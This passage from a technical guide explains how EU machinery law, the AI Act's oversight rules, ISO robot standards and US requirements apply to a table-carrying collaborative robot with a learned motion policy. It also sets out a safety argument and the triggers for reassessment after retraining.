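After any retraining, the new version starts again with replay and simulated partners, and its count of carries without a serious failure returns to zero. This is another reason to release small improvements together.

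## Checking the system against standards and law

The table-carrying robot needs more than good test results before it can be put to work. The law makes particular companies responsible for its safety, and technical standards describe accepted ways of achieving it. Most of these rules cover machines in general, so engineers have to work out how they apply to a robot that predicts its partner's actions.

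The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so a robot built for a laboratory study may work with participants without meeting the regulation. The exclusion doesn't cover using that robot in a warehouse.

### Who is responsible for what

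Suppose one company makes a robot arm. An integrator mounts it on a wheeled base, adds a gripper and installs a policy that a software company trained. A furniture warehouse then buys the robot and employs the person who works with it.

| Company | Main responsibility | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm's brakes, speed limits and stop functions | Stopping times, forces and the conditions under which the safety functions work |
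| Integrator | The complete robot in its task, including the gripper, the table and the pillar | Instructions, remaining risks and a declaration that the robot meets the law |
| Policy supplier | The quality of the policy, mostly under its contract | The exact version, its training data, known failures and notice of updates |
| Employer | Training, supervision, layout and maintenance | Accidents, near misses and changes in use |

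The Machinery Regulation places most duties on the manufacturer. An arm that can't do a specific job by itself counts as partly completed machinery, so its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. The integrator that turns the arm into a table-carrying robot is the manufacturer of the complete machine and has to assess the risks, keep the technical documents for at least ten years and affix the CE marking, which indicates that the machine meets EU requirements. An employer that builds a robot for its own use is also a manufacturer.

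A machine that lacks only the software for its intended application still counts as machinery. A company that sells a finished table-carrying robot and leaves the customer to download the policy therefore can't claim to have sold only parts.

The policy supplier becomes a manufacturer under the regulation if it separately sells software intended to perform a safety function. Otherwise, the integrator is responsible for a network it may be unable to inspect, and has to get the information it needs by contract.

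Authorities can request the source code or programming logic if they need it to check the machine. The regulation defines source code as something people can understand, but people can hardly understand millions of learned weights. Integrators should therefore also keep the training recordings, the test results and a copy of each installed version.

### What ISO 10218 covers

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for system integrators, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Rocking Robots reports that in the 2025 edition, Part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223.

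According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 2 now explicitly covers the robot application and the robot cell. An integrator therefore has to assess the arm together with its gripper, load, task and surroundings, because an arm that is harmless when empty can still crush a hand between a table and a pillar. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the American edition likewise no longer treats "collaborative robot" as a type of robot and considers the application instead.

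The new edition took its distance and contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. Machine Design expects that specification to become its own standard eventually, so the limits may move again, and engineers should check which document contains the current ones.

A safety function reduces a risk, for example by limiting the robot's speed or stopping it when someone comes too close. Part 1 used to require a few safety functions, but Machine Design reports that it now requires more than 20. Part 1 also divides robots into two classes and, according to ANSI, specifies a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, describes Class I robots as slower and less forceful. Class II includes most industrial robots and has stricter requirements. A robot strong enough to hold one end of a heavy table will probably be in Class II.

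Another standard, ISO 13849-1, expresses the reliability of a safety function as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, this probability must be below one in a million. To show this by testing alone with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 340 years of continuous operation. Engineers instead calculate the probability from component failure rates, build in redundancy and follow strict procedures to avoid design errors.

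Component failure rates are little help in judging a learned prediction, because a network can be wrong even when every component works perfectly. To meet the same target of at most one dangerous failure per million hours, a policy that makes 4,500 predictions an hour can have no more than one prediction in 4.5 billion lead to a dangerous failure.

The main changes that ANSI and Control Design list include no requirement specific to learned motion. The integrator still has to assess the risks of such motion and decide how much training data is enough and when a retrained policy needs new tests. Because Part 1 excludes applications with mobile platforms, the table carrier also needs a standard for its wheeled base, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks.

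### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Humanoids and other robots that must actively balance need different rules for stopping. ISO is developing a separate standard for industrial robots of this kind, ISO 25785-1, which was still a working draft in 2025. Drafts can change considerably, so builders should check its status before relying on it.

A robot arm on a stable base can usually stop, apply its brakes and switch off its motors, but a humanoid that switches off its motors may fall on its partner, along with whatever the two are carrying. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the power to its motors once it has stopped, but it allows the power to stay on where operation requires it, as long as the control system monitors and maintains the standstill.

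A balancing robot needs the second kind of stop, which works only while its sensors, software and motors all work. Its balance controller therefore helps protect the partner. In H2-COMPACT, the humanoid that follows the forces at its wrists, this controller is a trained network, so safety depends on a learned component even if a separate program limits everything the carrying policy does.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

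Under the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must first remove hazards through design, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left. A sign telling the partner to keep their hands away from the pillar therefore cannot replace limiting the robot's force.

Several requirements directly affect a robot that shares a load.

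| Requirement | Consequence for the table carrier |
|---|---|
| The machine must not start unexpectedly | False starts can be a legal problem as well as a nuisance |
| A held object must not fall | The gripper has to keep its hold when the power fails |
| An emergency stop must act quickly without creating additional risks | The integrator has to consider the jolt to the partner |
| Emergency stops are only a backup | A supervisor with a button can't replace force limits |
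| The design should avoid monitoring that needs long concentration | Watching all day for a rare failure is a poor safeguard |
| The design must allow for differences in size, strength and stamina | Weaker partners also need to be able to redirect the robot |

The control system of a machine with varying levels of autonomy and self-evolving behaviour or logic must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Where relevant, the machine must give operators an understandable explanation of what it is going to do and why. A robot that shows which side of the pillar it has chosen partly meets this requirement, but its partner might also need to know that the robot has detected an obstacle on the other side.

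Because the robot lifts the table, the requirements for lifting machinery may also apply. Powered lifting machinery must generally withstand a static test at 1.25 times its maximum working load and a moving test at 1.1 times that load. If the robot's maximum working load is 20 kg, the test loads are 25 kg and 22 kg.

The wheeled base is harder to classify because the regulation's categories don't fit a human-robot partnership well. A driver is responsible for the machine's movement and may walk beside it, but a machine controlled by someone on foot may move only while that person keeps operating a control. Autonomous mobile machinery performs its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. A robot that follows its own plan until someone pushes it seems closer to autonomous machinery.

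Autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Where relevant, it also needs a function that lets a supervisor remotely receive information and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate while that function is inactive. The supervisor can't steer with this function, so the integrator has to provide the partner's steering separately and explain in the risk assessment why the chosen category fits.

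### When learning affects a safety function

Annex I of the regulation lists machines that need special assessment. Part A includes safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes such systems when the manufacturer builds them into a machine, but then only those systems need the special assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an outside body must assess products in Part A.

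The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in use or also networks whose weights are fixed after training. Most deployed networks have fixed weights, so the answer affects most of them. Until authorities or courts settle it, a manufacturer that uses a fixed network in a safety function should consult an assessment body early rather than assume the network is exempt.

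Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. While in use, a policy could perhaps learn that its regular partner prefers the left side of the pillar, but it must not raise its own force limit just because that partner has never complained.

The manufacturer must also enable a log of safety software versions and interventions that remains available for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must keep data for one year on the safety-related decisions their safety software makes. A policy outside the safety functions may not fall under these rules, but investigators would still need its predictions to understand an accident.

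### Human oversight and the 2026 changes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it safely. For the table-carrying robot, the human partner is often better placed to do this than a supervisor.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's technical requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including requirements for human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

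| Date | Rules for a new robot |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 machinery directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| By 2 August 2028 | The Machinery Regulation with added requirements for high-risk AI |

For up to about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without an equivalent of Article 14, though with its existing rules on stopping, ergonomics and communication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

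The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure may endanger people or property. The introduction to the law excludes from the first group functions that serve only automation, convenience or performance.

A policy meant only to move the table efficiently does not fall into the first group, but it could fall into the second if a wrong prediction can injure the partner, even if the policy is called a convenience feature. A separate force limit would support the argument that the policy's failure does not endanger anyone, but only if the limit works in practice.

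Harmonised standards on AI are also not yet available under the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP. For high-risk systems, manufacturers may in the meantime rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act that cover the relevant requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises basing risk assessments on current technical standards for now, and considering the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

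### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of CE marking for machinery. Its version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is voluntary, but employers must keep their workplaces free from recognised serious hazards, and a published standard can help show that a hazard was recognised. PLC Masters, a training provider, says that R15.06 has a third part, for companies that use robots, that turns earlier guidance into requirements. Requirements for these companies suit the table carrier because many of its risks depend on how the employer trains partners and arranges the room.

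### Does the partner's safety depend on the prediction?

Engineers and lawyers need to know whether the policy only proposes movements or its predictions also help keep the partner safe. The same network can do either, depending on how the engineer connects it to the rest of the robot.

In the earlier protective-distance example, a policy that wrongly predicts a slow partner does little harm as long as the safety software still assumes the partner may move fast. If the software uses the prediction to permit a smaller distance, the same error can cause a collision.

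| | The policy only proposes movements | The prediction is part of a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a wrong prediction | Delay, discomfort or a pull up to the set limit | A contact or pull above the limit |
| Evidence needed | The limits hold for any command the policy could send | Dangerous errors are rare enough for that safety function |
| EU assessment | The manufacturer can often do it alone | An outside body has to assess systems that count as self-evolving |
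| After retraining | Repeat the tests of performance and teamwork | Assess the safety function again as well |

An engineer can test whether the partner's protection depends on the policy by replacing the policy with a program that sends the most dangerous commands it can. The program should drive the table at the partner, reverse direction rapidly and try to open the gripper. If every limit holds on a test rig, the protection does not depend on the policy sending safe commands. The engineer also has to verify the safety software and the reliability of its sensors, because no set of commands tests for every fault.

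Some parts of the safety function are easy to miss. A neural network that locates the human partner in camera images is part of it if the safety software uses that location. So is a network that recognises whether the gripper holds a screwdriver or a sponge, if the permitted speed depends on which object it holds. A failure monitor is also part of it if the designer relies on its alarm to prevent an injury.

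A prediction that has to protect the partner needs much stronger evidence. The engineer has to measure prediction errors while people work with the robot, at the distances and speeds it will use, and check them separately for each person. The system also needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations and return to worst-case limits. Even then, a conformal bound that fails 5% of the time falls far short of the requirement that a safety function fail dangerously less than once in a million hours.

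Designers can avoid most of this burden by letting predictions tighten the limits but never relax them.

### What accident records can show

No injury caused by a joint policy appears to be publicly documented. This is weak evidence of safety, because these robots have worked mostly in laboratories, with light loads and an experimenter nearby.

Accident records would also miss much of the harm. American employers must report deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and the loss of an eye directly to the federal safety agency. European accident statistics generally cover injuries that keep someone off work for more than three days. Neither would include the bumped hands in the radio assembly. If a robot pulled a table the wrong way and strained the partner's back, the employer might record a lifting injury without mentioning the robot.

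Even a detailed accident report may not include the policy's version or its predictions. The records also don't count successful handovers or carries, so nobody can use them to calculate an accident rate. The Machinery Regulation requires the Commission to consider serious "close calls" as well as accidents when it decides which machines need special assessment, but it can only consider close calls that someone has recorded.

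Employers should keep their own log of near misses and unwanted contacts. For each one, the robot could save data from the ten seconds before and after, including the forces, the predicted and actual movements, the software version and any action by the safety filter. The human partner should also report which way each was trying to go, since the sensors can't record a choice that the partner gave up without pushing.

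### A safety argument for the table

A safety argument sets out what the manufacturer claims, the evidence for it and the assumptions it depends on. Here, the manufacturer claims that a trained adult can carry tables with this robot past fixed obstacles in mapped rooms. The robot's share of the load is at most 20 kg, and contacts and pulls stay below the set limits.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
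|---|---|---|
| No command from the policy can exceed the contact or pulling limits | Analysis of the safety software, deliberately dangerous commands and force measurements on a test rig | The sensors work, and the model of the table and walls is accurate |
| The table does not fall during a stop or power failure | Load tests at 25 and 22 kg, and power cuts during turns | The gripper suits the table, and the partner keeps hold of the other end |
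| The partner can redirect or stop the robot in time | Measured push forces and stopping distances with people of different strengths | The controls work with both hands on the table |
| The partner can tell which side the robot will take | Correct guesses at least 1.5 metres before the pillar | The partner has practised with this version |
| Serious failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 carries | 3,900 supervised carries by 130 people without one | Later partners, rooms and loads resemble those in the test |

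The last claim can't support the argument alone. At 40 carries a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still allow a serious failure every 25 working days on average. Not all of these failures would injure someone, since the test plan also counts dropped tables and excessive forces, but the rate is far too high to rely on the robot's policy for safety. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on the first two claims, and the supervised carries test whether their assumptions hold in real use.

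Under the Machinery Regulation, retraining makes the robot a new machine in law only if it counts as a substantial modification. This is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties.

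For example, the warehouse might retrain the policy to carry tables faster and then need a new scanner and different safety software to protect people. If the integrator had not planned for this change, the warehouse could become the manufacturer of the modified robot. An update that the integrator planned, within the same speed and force limits, would probably not make the warehouse the manufacturer. But the original risk assessment has to cover the foreseeable effects of such updates, so a vague promise of future improvements is not enough.

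An engineer should reassess the robot more often than this legal definition requires.

| Change | What to assess again |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy, same safety software and limits | Steering, predictability and failure rate, plus a short check that the limits still hold |
| Longer execution horizon or different handling of pushes | The same, with particular attention to swaying and override times |
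| New safety software, sensor, gripper or speed limit | All five claims |
| Heavier or sharper load | All five claims, starting with contact limits and grip |
| New room or a different group of partners | The map, the clamping hazards and the tests with people |

Keeping the safety software separate from the policy makes the policy easier to update, because the evidence for the force limits and the grip remains largely valid when the policy changes. A safety function that relied on the policy's predictions would need new evidence after every retraining.

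Some triggers involve no change to the robot. A near miss may show that partners let go of the table more often than the tests suggested, or experienced partners may stop watching the robot and leave their hands near the pillar. The integrator should then reopen the claims that depended on earlier assumptions about how partners behave.
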